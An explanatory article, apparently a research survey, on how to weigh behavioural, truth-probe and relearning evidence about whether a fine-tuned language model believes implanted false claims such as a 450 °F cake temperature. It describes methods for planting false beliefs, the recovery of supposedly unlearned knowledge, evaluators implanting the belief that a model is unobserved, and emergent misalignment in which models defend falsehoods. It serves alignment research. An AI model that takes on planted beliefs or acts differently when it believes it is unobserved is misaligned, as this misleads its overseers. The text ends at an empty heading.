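# Weighing conflicting evidence about what a fine-tuned language model believes

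## Three kinds of evidence about what a fine-tuned model believes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining, after which it can answer many factual questions. They can then change some of its answers by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen text. Researchers have fine-tuned models to assert false claims, sometimes to study the result and sometimes to overwrite knowledge they consider dangerous. It is hard to tell whether such a model believes the new claim or only says it, and different ways of checking can give conflicting results.

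An ordinary model will tell you to bake a cake at about 350 °F (177 °C). Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models to hold that the standard temperature is 450 °F. They combined this claim with other bad advice, such as using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and graded the whole set "egregious", their label for claims that obviously conflict with basic knowledge. The example here uses only the temperature. "Cakes bake at 450 °F" is the implanted claim, the one that fine-tuning trains the model to assert or treat as true, and "cakes bake at 350 °F" is the original claim, which the model accepted before.

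Asking what a model believes doesn't require assuming that it is conscious. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) count a model as believing a fact when it behaves as if it does. This definition is convenient, but it makes behaviour decisive before anyone has looked at other evidence. A more neutral question is whether the 450 °F figure now plays the same role in the model as facts learned in pretraining. If it does, that doesn't imply that the model has experiences or feelings.

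### What fine-tuning changes

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. In one step of training, the model processes a passage and, at each token (a word or piece of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software computes a loss, which is high where the model gave the actual next token a low probability, and then shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. After training on thousands of passages in which cakes bake at 450 °F, the model gives "450" a high probability in similar passages.

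Nothing in this procedure refers to beliefs, and many different changes to the weights would lower the loss equally well. The network might come to use the new temperature wherever baking matters, or it might only learn to produce "450" when someone asks about cakes. If the training text consists only of such questions and their answers, the loss is the same for both outcomes.

The effect of fine-tuning depends a lot on the training text. Assertion-level fine-tuning targets what the model says about a claim, but not what it infers from the claim. Training on question-and-answer pairs is one example, and training on many paraphrases of a single description is close to it. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead trains the model on many machine-written documents, written as if the implanted claim were true. Slocum and colleagues begin with what they call a universe context, which is a description,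 several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including its background and consequences. A language model then proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises them after critiquing them. The researchers train on 40,000 of these documents, about 500 tokens each, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They include the web pages partly to stop the model from bringing up the implanted claim, such as one about cake temperatures, in unrelated conversations.

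An oven manual and a bakery's safety notice rely on the temperature in different ways, so a memorised sentence should not help much in predicting both. When Slocum and colleagues held the number of documents fixed, paraphrases did about as well as varied documents on direct questions but clearly worse on tests of wider use.

Assertion-level training can use conversations as well as documents. The same researchers also generated chats, including one that tells a user planning a course for apprentice bakers that 450 °F is a universally recognised standard and supports this with invented chemistry. Training on both sides of such chats worked as well as training on documents. But when the researchers began each chat with an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true, then removed it for testing, the model did not retain the claims. Training on assertions can also affect more than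 what a model asserts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training on political opinions stated in conversation. The resulting shift faded as questions moved further from the training topics, but it still influenced a downstream task on gender bias. "Assertion-level" therefore describes what the training aims at, and how far the effect spreads has to be measured.

### Behavioural evidence

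Behavioural evidence is what the model says, infers and does across prompts, tasks and challenges, with its weights held fixed. If the model was fine-tuned on a claim about oven temperature, the simplest test is to ask it how hot the oven should be. But a direct answer is also the easiest thing to train, so it provides little evidence about anything else.

A model that merely repeats a claim is less likely to draw inferences from it. Slocum and colleagues test for inferences by asking about heat-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, or for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning cake temperature. Hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner, so a model reasoning from 450 °F should give a different estimate. To test actions, they ask the model to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a sample recipe, and check which temperature it uses. To test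 resistance to challenge, they tell the model that it was just fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, ask it to find the error in a passage that states the implanted claim, or have a second model argue against it over four turns of conversation.

All of this produces text, which researchers have to turn into a number. Slocum and colleagues use another language model to sort each response as fitting the implanted claim, fitting the original claim, or ambiguous. They discard the ambiguous responses and report the share of the remainder that fits the implanted claim. This rate can be much higher than the share of all responses that fit the claim. In a made-up example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 36 fit the implanted 450 °F, 4 fit the original 350 °F, and 60 are too vague to sort. The reported rate is 36/40, or 90%, although only 36% of all the answers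 fit 450 °F.

A more basic limit is that training can make a model report a belief for reasons unconnected with how it reaches its answers. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that behaviour alone cannot prove belief, so they also look inside the model.

### Truth probes

As a model reads a statement, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's activations. A truth probe is a linear classifier that takes the activations for one token at one layer, written as a vector h, and outputs a number between 0 and 1:

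p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a vector of the same length as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and b is a single number. Researchers usually take h at the statement's last token, because the model has not processed the whole statement before that token.

To build the probe, they collect statements on other subjects that they already know to be true or false, record h for each, and use logistic regression to find the w and b that bring p close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. They then apply the probe to statements about cakes without changing w and b. Slocum and colleagues used 200 statements that place real-world entities in categories such as "company" or "plant", some correctly and some not, and took activations from layer 35 of a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. They also checked that the probe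 worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.

For the test, they complete a multiple-choice question once with each answer and score both versions. Suppose w·h + b is 2 for the version with 450 °F and −1 for the version with 350 °F. Then p is about 0.88 for the implanted claim and 0.27 for the original, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the probe classifies the first as true and the second as false. Their measure of implanted belief counts only full reversals like this one. Because the probe scores each statement separately, it can also classify both as true or both as false.

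The value p is the probe's estimate that h belongs with the true statements in the probe's training set. Inferring what the model believes from p takes a further argument, and Slocum and colleagues offer a modest one. If the probe misclassifies implanted claims, this suggests that the model genuinely believes them, whereas correct classification suggests that the model's representations track the truth better than its answers do. Probes can also be applied to related claims. For instance, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses them to test whether training a model on the discovery of a new planet in 2025 also shifts its credence that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026.

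### Recovery evidence

Recovery evidence is about how readily the original claim returns when someone trains the model further. The obvious experiment, training it on "cakes bake at 350 °F" and counting the steps until it learns the claim, is difficult to interpret. A model that had never been trained on the fact would learn it too, and it is hard to say how few steps would suggest that the fine-tuned model had retained it.

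Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way round this. They were studying unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose knowledge, and one of the methods they tested trains the model on incorrect answers, much as one would to implant a false claim. They split the facts that unlearning had targeted into two sets, T and V, such that nobody could guess the facts in V from those in T. Then they retrained the model on T and tested it on V. If answers in V come back although the retraining never touched them, the information was still in the weights. Their measure is

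recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

If the numerator is 60% accuracy and the denominator is 75%, the recovery rate is 80%. This ratio does not correct for guessing. On four-option questions, a model that has lost all the tested knowledge will still get about 25% right, which gives a recovery rate of about one third (25/75).

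A relearning test for cakes would involve implanting false claims about many kitchen facts, retraining the model on the truth about some of them, and then asking about cake temperature. The facts have to be independent, which is awkward for baking because the temperatures are related. A model that relearns the right temperature for muffins and cupcakes could reasonably infer the one for cakes. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) had the same problem when editing which sports athletes play, and rejects the relearning test where a model retrained on half of the basketball players could infer what the other half play.

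Some recovery experiments involve no training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes recovering supposedly forgotten answers by adding to the prompt a phrase that directs the model to certain key words. Because the weights don't change, such results belong with behavioural evidence.

### Suppression, revision and in-between belief

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers "450 °F". One hypothesis is suppression, in which the model still holds the original claim but training stops it from giving that answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses the term "superficial unlearning" for a similar case, in which the target information stays in the model and may be reactivated. Another hypothesis is belief revision, in which the implanted claim has replaced the original in the model's answers, inferences and actions. The third is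 in-between belief, a concept from philosophical work on belief. It describes a state in which it is not quite right to say that the subject believes the claim, or to deny it.

| Hypothesis | Truth probe | Behaviour | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 350 °F scores as true, 450 °F as false | 450 °F in the kinds of answer that training covered; 350 °F may surface in inferences, actions or under challenge | 350 °F returns readily after retraining on independent facts |
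| Belief revision | 450 °F scores as true, 350 °F as false | 450 °F in answers, inferences and actions, and under challenge | 350 °F returns no more readily than a fact the model never knew |
| In-between belief | Scores shift with the wording, or fall near the cutoff | 450 °F in some kinds of situation, 350 °F in others | 350 °F returns for some kinds of question and not for others |

The problem is harder when the evidence doesn't fit just one of these rows. For example, a model might answer 450 °F when asked but write 350 °F into the code for the oven. This fits suppression, if training affected only the answers, but it fits in-between belief equally well. Slocum and colleagues report a broadly similar split in a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a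 text that stated it.

Or suppose that the model's behaviour and the probe both favour 450 °F, but retraining on independent facts still brings 350 °F back. The model may have held the original claim all along, or it may have revised its belief while its weights kept a record of the old answer, just as people who change their minds can usually tell you what they used to think. A probe that classes 350 °F as true in a model that otherwise acts on 450 °F is similarly ambiguous. Suppression may be very thorough, or the probe may be detecting something that correlates with truth, such as how often people state a claim, since most cake recipes use 350 °F. In-between belief is compatible with nearly any mixture of results, so it is hard to refute, which is something of a weakness in a hypothesis.

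There are five main views on how to settle such conflicts:

- Behaviour decides, so a model that speaks, reasons and acts on 450 °F believes it, whatever a probe outputs.
- Internal representations decide, because training can change what a model says without changing what it represents as true.
- Recoverability decides, because a claim that comes back without being taught again was never really gone.
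- No single kind of evidence is enough, and one should ascribe belief only on the strength of several kinds taken together.
- Where the evidence stays mixed, there may be no hidden answer to find, and the mixture is itself a state of in-between belief.

Whether a fine-tuned model really believes an implanted claim matters to anyone who edits a model's knowledge. Developers might replace dangerous knowledge with a plausible falsehood, but if this only suppresses the original knowledge, someone who can fine-tune the weights may recover it. Evaluators might implant the claim that the model is not being tested, to see what it does when it thinks nobody is checking. If the model only acts as if it believes that claim, its good behavior is weak evidence of how it will act once deployed.

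In an honesty test, the same output can be honest or dishonest, depending on what the model believes. A model that gives 450 °F as the baking temperature for cakes while still believing it is 350 °F is asserting something it does not believe. If its belief has changed to 450 °F, the model is sincere but mistaken.

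## Recorded cases in which the evidence disagreed

Two studies report such conflicts in useful detail. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in models and compared the models' behaviour with the results of truth probes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to speak as historical figures and measured whether the models also took on the false beliefs of the period. Neither group retrained its models to see whether an original claim returned, so the conflicts are either between a probe and behaviour or between two tests of the same kind.

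### Twenty-four false claims and three ways to implant them

Slocum and colleagues set out to measure belief depth, or how closely an implanted claim resembles knowledge from pretraining. They divide it into generality (whether the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly), robustness (whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument) and internal representation (whether the claim's activations resemble those of true statements).

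The 24 claims fall into four grades of plausibility. Nine are egregious, including the cake temperature and the claims that honeybees fly faster than 80 mph and that the Berlin Wall was not built until late 1989. Five are subtle technical falsehoods that sound reasonable until someone checks them, such as the claim that Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane. Another five describe events before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its pretraining text ends. One of these is that Kansas voters approved an amendment in August 2022 removing abortion protections from the state constitution, though they actually rejected it. The last five describe events after the cutoff, so nothing in the model's pretraining contradicts them.

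High scores on the after-cutoff claims are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers mostly picked surprising real events and implanted the claim that they had not happened, which was often plausible to the untrained model anyway. Plausibility also matters in the other grades. The probability that the untrained model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted how well SDF would work, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. The model's direct ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, were much less predictive.

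The main experiments implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B and compared SDF with two other methods. One was prompting, for which Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best. Prompting is a useful comparison because it doesn't change the weights, so the model still has whatever knowledge it had before.

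The other method was mechanistic editing with an algorithm called AlphaEdit. It looks for a layer that holds a fact and changes the weights there so that the activations for a subject ("the optimal temperature for cake baking") lead to a new object ("450F"). It also restricts the change to avoid disturbing other facts. AlphaEdit works on short sentences, so the researchers had to break each universe context into short sentences that each made a single claim.

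Mechanistic editing did badly on nearly everything. Prompting and SDF both did well on generality, except with egregious claims. One subtle claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices derived from Fibonacci ratios, a discovery credited to an invented Dr Elena Marconi. The researchers asked each model whether a master's programme in finance should require psychology courses. The SDF and prompted models recommended them and cited Marconi's research. The mechanistically edited model weighed both sides without mentioning her.

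### Prompted models pass the probe and give way under challenge

The standard truth probe also gave similar results for prompting and SDF. Under both methods, it usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original claim as false, again except for the most egregious claims. The probe results and the ordinary behavioural tests alone would give little reason to think that the two methods had different effects.

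In the robustness tests, the warning that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false lowered the SDF models' scores only slightly but lowered the prompted models' scores substantially. The prompted model now said that the Kansas amendment had failed, while the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information". In the four-turn debate on the same subject, the prompted model finally conceded that its account was problematic, although it never quite gave up the claim. The SDF model kept producing reasons why a narrow victory could have had such large effects.

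Under challenge, a prompted model has instructions to accept the claim and instructions to distrust it, while an SDF model has only the instructions to distrust it. Some of the difference between their responses could come from how the model handles conflicting instructions, so the result doesn't establish that the probe was wrong about the prompted model or that the challenge exposed what it really believed.

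The two results are also hard to compare because the researchers took the probe reading in one context and measured the behaviour in another. When Slocum and colleagues ran the standard probe with the instruction to scrutinise in place, it also classified the implanted claims as true less often, and the drop was larger for prompted models than for SDF models. So the probe and the behaviour moved in the same direction once the context matched. The conflict is sharpest when a probe reading taken without a challenge is compared with behaviour under one.

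Ordinary questions can fail to distinguish a model that believes a false claim from one that is pretending to. The researchers gave the false universe context to a model that had not been trained on it and told the model to pretend that the context was true. It scored well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, as a believer would, but its scores dropped when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In situations where the false answer would cause real harm, it also gave up subtle claims and claims about events before its training cutoff much more readily than the SDF models did.

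### The inverse-cube law of gravity

Under Newton's law, the force between two masses is F = Gm₁m₂/r², so doubling the distance r reduces the force to a quarter. The implanted claim changes the exponent to 3, which would reduce it to an eighth. The model trained on this claim used it to solve physics problems, and the claim also influenced its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. This wider influence makes it harder to explain why the model rejected the inverse-cube law in the critique test.

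In this test, the researchers first ask the model an open-ended question and get an answer that fits the implanted claim. They then tell the model that another language model with some false beliefs wrote the answer, and ask it to identify what is false. Finally, they ask the original question again. For egregious claims, this substantially reduced belief in the implanted claim. The reduction was smaller when the researchers told the model that it had written the answer itself, which makes it somewhat harder to infer a stable belief from the result.

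The request explains part of the effect, because it states that something in the text is false and the law of gravity is the obvious candidate. But telling a model to find an error is evidently not enough to make it reject whatever it was trained on, since the same request had much less influence on more plausible claims. When the SDF model in the Kansas case was pressed to find the error, it made a muddled remark about whether the courts had blocked a six-week abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

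The gravity model's split is also consistent with the results of another test, Context Comparison, in which researchers show the model the full true and false universe contexts together and ask which is more likely to be correct. Neither SDF nor prompting scored high on egregious claims, even though SDF did considerably better on open-ended questions about them. It seems to matter whether the model is shown the original claim, or at least told to look for a mistake.

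Extra thinking time did not have the same effect. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. The model reversed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and for egregious claims the reversals mostly went from the implanted claim to the original. In one transcript about baking a cake, it noted that 350 °F is common advice but still settled on 450 °F.

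When the researchers staged a web search that returned the true account, the fine-tuned model's belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. But for most types of claim, a model that had not been trained on the false claims adopted them at a comparable rate when a staged search returned the false account. A model that accepts whatever a search returns would change its answers in both cases, so the test provides little information about what the fine-tuned model believed beforehand.

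Belief rates also depend on how many different documents the model is trained on. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly write "ignore below" in comments. A model trained on 40,000 different documents gave answers to open-ended questions that fitted the claim 80% of the time. The rate was 50% with 2,000 documents, repeated to keep the total amount of training the same. A mixed result can therefore come from having too few different documents, and may not need a deeper explanation.

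### Standard and adversarial probes

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe only on ordinary facts. They also used a test that is much harder to pass, which they call adversarial probing. It searches for any linear boundary that groups implanted falsehoods with other falsehoods while still classifying true statements correctly.

For this experiment they implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones into a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained it, for a total of 60 subjects. They trained each probe on layer 15 activations from true and false statements about 59 of the subjects and tested it on the one left out. They included the implanted true claims because a probe that only detected whether a claim came from synthetic documents would misclassify them.

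The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. The exceptions were the five after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims, all implanted by SDF. The probes identified the subtle claims as false, although SDF models defend such claims well in conversation and the standard probe mostly classifies them as true.

When the researchers left the implanted true claims out of the probes' training data, the probes detected more of the before-cutoff claims, presumably because they could use traces of synthetic training as well as falsity. They still could not distinguish any of the after-cutoff claims from ordinary knowledge.

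Both results can be correct. An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so a claim's activation can fall on the true side of the line that separates everyday truths from everyday falsehoods and still differ from genuine knowledge in some other direction. Slocum and colleagues point out that being able to distinguish such a claim from genuine knowledge does not show that the model disbelieves it, because fine-tuning may leave marks unrelated to truth.

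The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers used the standard probe on a 70B model with one implanted claim, but the adversarial probes on an 8B model with 40. To save computation, they also left out the ordinary web pages that they normally mix with the synthetic documents. They justify the smaller model by arguing that belief depth stays the same or increases with size, which is reasonable. But because they used different models, nobody has yet shown that the two kinds of probe give conflicting results about a claim in the same model.

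The standard probe's high readings come from multiple-choice questions. On statements in chat format, its readings for prompting and SDF were more moderate, and it also classified many false claims as true in the untrained model, so it probably transfers less well to that format. Slocum and colleagues summarize SDF as a partial success at changing what models genuinely believe.

### Historical personas

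A model role-playing Charles Darwin in 1882 may say that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. Sturgeon and colleagues studied whether such a model also represents the aether as real. Their main experiments used 15 personas: ten historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

For each persona, a language model generated 120 false statements that the person would have accepted ("era-believed") and 120 false statements on matching topics that the person would have rejected ("era-false"). Comparing the two sets is useful because a change in worldview should affect mainly the era-believed set, whereas training that makes a model more accepting of falsehoods in general should affect both sets similarly.

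Three kinds of fine-tuning produced the results that matter here:

- Persona fine-tuning trains the model on 300 in-character answers for each persona.
- Character training begins with a short written description of the person's voice and worldview. Another model uses it to write answers, and training teaches the target model to prefer these to its own out-of-character answers. The target model then trains on in-character descriptions of itself.
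- Emergent misalignment is an effect in which training on a narrow set of harmful material makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The main version here used bad medical advice.

Persona fine-tuning used the same 300 questions for every person, including "Who are you?" and "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?", and the answers need not mention the aether. The false beliefs mostly have to come from what the model already associates with the person. A low score in this study is therefore weak evidence about what happens when training targets a claim directly.

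#### How the study measured belief

The probe measure is called lift. The researchers train a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, and train a new one for each fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change the direction that separates true from false. They then rescale the scores so that false statements average 0 and true statements average 1:

z = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

lift = z after fine-tuning − z before

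Here s is the probe's score for the statements of interest, m_F is its average score for known falsehoods and m_T is its average score for known truths. Suppose that m_F is −4 and m_T is 4, both before and after fine-tuning. If the score for the era-believed statements rises from −2 to −1.6, z rises from 0.25 to 0.30, so the lift is 0.05, or a twentieth of the distance between the two averages.

For character training, Sturgeon and colleagues report the lift for era-believed statements minus the lift for era-false statements. This gap measures how much further the persona's own errors moved than other errors on the same topics. They place it next to the other methods' lifts as though all were on the same scale, but a gap of 0.12 and a lift of 0.12 needn't reflect the same amount of movement.

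The researchers adapted two behavioural measures from the belief-depth tests. In the challenge test, they write the false claim into the conversation as something the model has already said, then reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The defence rate is the share of conversations in which the model stands by the claim. In the generalisation test, they follow the claim with a question whose answer depends on it. The consistency rate is the share of answers that fit the claim. Both tests count an evasive answer against belief, whereas Slocum and colleagues discard ambiguous answers. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

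| Fine-tuning | Model | Probe measure | Defence rate | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Llama 3.3 70B | lift +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Persona fine-tuning | Qwen 3 8B | lift +0.04 | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Character training | Llama 3.3 70B | gap +0.124 (layer 30), +0.201 (layer 56) | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Character training | Qwen 3 8B | gap +0.089 | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Emergent misalignment | Llama 3.3 70B | lift +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

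#### Persona fine-tuning

After persona fine-tuning, Llama answered 98.4% of questions about its name, birthplace, era and similar details in character. But the probe's readings hardly changed, and the model abandoned most of the persona's false beliefs after one mild challenge. It often did so while still speaking as Darwin or Curie, so it was not simply dropping the role.

The 14.2% defence rate does reflect something about the persona, since the same models defended only 0.5% of the era-false statements. They defended 64.9% of the statements that were both true and accepted at the time. The models also tended to defend statements with higher probe scores more often. Across 1,800 era-believed statements, the defence rate was about 7% for those with a probe score one standard deviation below average and 27% for those one standard deviation above. The correlation is only 0.21, so a probe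 score is a poor guide to whether the model will defend a particular statement.

#### Character training on Qwen 3 8B

On Llama, character training produced a fairly coherent change. The models defended most of the claims believed in their personas' eras, used them in later reasoning, and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model. The probe gap was positive for all 15 personas.

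Qwen 3 8B is the more difficult case. Its defence rate of 41.6% is more than twice the rate for persona fine-tuning on the same model, and close to the 43% for emergent misalignment. More than half of its answers to follow-up questions were consistent with the false claim. This behaviour suggests that the model adopted many of the persona's beliefs. But relative to matched falsehoods, the statements believed in the persona's era moved less than a tenth of the way from false to true.

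Sturgeon and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. In one caption, they say the shift in representation appears only on Llama, but elsewhere they report the gap of +0.089 on Qwen and note that it is positive for all 15 personas. The second description fits their numbers better. The shift on Qwen is consistent but small, and nobody has established how large a shift to expect if the model's belief had changed.

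The results also depend on the choice of probe. With a probe retrained on each fine-tuned model, the gap on Qwen is larger for character training (+0.089) than for persona fine-tuning (+0.047). With the probe from the original model, the order reverses, with a gap of +0.050 for character training and +0.089 for persona fine-tuning. The two probes therefore give opposite rankings of how much each kind of training affected the model's representations, although the behavioural tests clearly show which had the greater effect on its behaviour. The probes also give different results on Llama, where the character-training gap at layer 56 is +0.201 with retrained probes and about +0.04 with the original one.

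All of these models also had a prompt during testing that told them who they were. A model told to be Darwin might defend Darwin's beliefs whether or not it shares them. The prompt may have contributed to the difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because persona fine-tuned models had the same kind of prompt and backed down far more often.

#### Emergent misalignment

The probe lift, the defence rate and the consistency rate are all high for the misaligned Llama model, but they don't clearly agree because they cover different sets of statements. The lift of +0.28 comes from two categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible for them. The defence and consistency rates cover 390 statements in 13 categories, including some ordinary facts used as controls.

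Probe lift and defence rate clearly conflicted on the controls. For false statements such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", the probe lift on Llama was effectively zero, at about +0.01. Yet the model also defended false control statements at high rates once the researchers had inserted them into its replies. Across the 13 categories, lift was unrelated to consistency and at most weakly related to defence. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute this to the model's general tendency to stick to whatever it has just said. If they are right, a high defence rate can occur without much belief, at least in a model with this sort of training.

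That rigidity was greater for false statements than for true ones, so ordinary stubbornness does not explain it. The misaligned Llama model defended 56% of false statements and 35% of true ones. On Qwen 3 8B the figures were 43% and 21%. The models without this training defended true statements more often than false ones.

#### Conflicts at equal amounts of training

Misalignment training and persona training might differ in their effects only because one used more data. A control experiment tested this using models trained on Ada Lovelace's persona with the same number of examples and the same settings as the misaligned models. Misalignment training still led to far more defence and consistency. The comparison also found two more conflicts in the evidence.

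After fine-tuning on 7,049 examples, the Lovelace version of Llama had a probe lift of +0.17, more than three times the average for persona fine-tuning in the main experiment. But it defended only 3.3% of the persona's false beliefs. This is the reverse of the Qwen case, because the representation shifted without a matching change in behaviour under challenge.

With 4,000 training examples, the misaligned version of Qwen 3 8B had a probe lift of only +0.03, but it defended 40.8% of the false claims and reasoned consistently from 65.8%. With 7,049 examples, the lift was almost ten times as large, at +0.29, but the defence rate was lower, at 32.5%. Each rate comes from 120 conversations, so the fall in defence could easily be chance, but the model showed no increase in defence to match the larger lift. The two behavioural tests also disagreed, because the consistency rate rose to 79.2%.

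### The patterns of conflict

The table lists the conflicts from both studies. In the rows on personas and misalignment, "the claim" means a false statement that may never have appeared in the training.

| Study | Case | Evidence that the model accepts the claim | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | Prompted Llama 3.3 70B | Standard probe reads most claims as true; the model uses them in related tasks | The model gives way when told to scrutinise its beliefs, and often in debate |
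| Slocum and colleagues | SDF, inverse-cube gravity | The model solves physics problems with the false law | The model identifies the law as false when critiquing a text |
| Slocum and colleagues | SDF, subtle claims | Standard probe mostly reads them as true; the model defends them | Adversarial probes on Llama 3.1 8B classify them as false |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Persona fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B | The model speaks in character in 98.4% of answers about its identity | Lift of +0.05; 14.2% defence |
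| Sturgeon and colleagues | Character training, Qwen 3 8B | 41.6% defence; 53.8% consistency | Gap of +0.089, or +0.050 with the original model's probe |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Emergent misalignment, Llama 3.3 70B, false control statements | High rates of defence and consistency | Lift of about +0.01 |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Lovelace persona, Llama 3.3 70B, 7,049 examples | Lift of +0.17 | 3.3% defence; 25.8% consistency |
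| Sturgeon and colleagues | Emergent misalignment, Qwen 3 8B, 4,000 examples | 40.8% defence; 65.8% consistency | Lift of +0.03 |

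## The view that behaviour decides

Someone who holds that behaviour decides can settle several of these conflicts. On this view, the Lovelace model did not believe its persona's false claims, despite its raised probe score, because it gave up nearly all of them under a mild challenge. The models that defended subtle falsehoods after SDF and used them in related tasks did believe them, even if an adversarial probe can identify those falsehoods. Only the cases of mixed behaviour remain difficult. Philosophers who defend this view argue mainly from how people use the word "belief" and what they use it for.

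### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, whether or not anyone ever does. Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to have tendencies to act, infer and react in a certain pattern. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 350 °F will say so if asked, set the oven accordingly, doubt a recipe that gives 450 °F, and expect anyone who follows it to burn the cake. These tendencies hold only when other things are equal. A baker who wants to ruin a rival's cake might recommend 450 °F because she believes that 350 °F is right.

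Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, distinguish wide dispositionalism, which counts tendencies to have conscious experiences as part of belief, from narrow dispositionalism, which leaves them out. They quote a narrow version from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which believing P means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if P and your other beliefs were true. Since what you do then depends on your desires as well as your beliefs, no single act can establish a belief. If a model writes 450 °F into a recipe, it may believe the figure and aim to help, or it may disbelieve it and aim to give the answer the user seems to expect. Only its behaviour in other situations can distinguish these explanations.

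The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a broad version of this view in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. Superficialism holds that readily observable facts about a subject entirely determine what it believes. These facts include its behaviour, conscious experience and tendencies to draw conclusions or form intentions, but not its brain states or the low-level workings of its mind. By the same reasoning, a language model's activations do not count either.

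His first argument appeals to intuitions about two cases. The first is an alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible, but who speaks, acts, feels and reasons exactly like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous. He suggests that most people would say the alien believes they are hideous. The second is a creature with insides like ours that never avoids plaid dungarees, never thinks less of anyone who wears them, and never agrees with a friend who calls them ugly. Most people would deny that this creature believes they are hideous, whatever its brain contains.

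His second argument is about why people care about belief. You want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees so that you can predict what she will buy, say and feel. If half of your friends turned out to have a different internal architecture, and philosophers reserved "belief" for the other half, you would want a new word for what both groups have in common, and it would soon be more useful than "belief". Schwitzgebel also answers the charge that his view is unscientific. Psychologists study extraversion as a pattern of behaviour and experience, without defining it by whatever brain structure produces it in humans, and he thinks belief should be treated the same way.

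Because he counts conscious experience as part of belief, Schwitzgebel thinks that a system without any could be at most a borderline believer. For such systems he introduces "belief*", which requires only the behaviour and the inferences. On his conditions, a model has the belief* that cakes bake at 450 °F if

- it consistently gives that figure when asked;
- it often gives or relies on the figure when it is relevant to something else;
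- it rarely denies the claim, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- it commonly draws conclusions from the claim when they matter to what it is about to write;
- it keeps these tendencies unless it encounters new evidence against the claim.

Only the first condition and part of the third concern direct answers. A model that has learned only to reply "450 °F" to questions about cakes therefore falls well short of the standard, which is more demanding than the view's name suggests. Schwitzgebel applied these conditions to the models of early 2025 and judged that they generally failed, except perhaps on common knowledge such as the capital of France. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered that iron is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, then listed the elements and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

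Interpretationism leads to similar verdicts for different reasons. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, its best-known defenders, held that a system has beliefs if an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour as rational given those beliefs. In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman formulated the view as the claim that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

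One objection is that this view gives beliefs to thermometers, since one can predict what a thermometer will show by supposing that it believes the room is warm and wants to report it. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini present him, Dennett replies that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. For a fine-tuned model, the rival explanation is that training linked "450 °F" to questions about cakes. To justify saying that the model has a belief, an interpreter needs behaviour that this explanation would not have predicted.

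### What a probe can contribute

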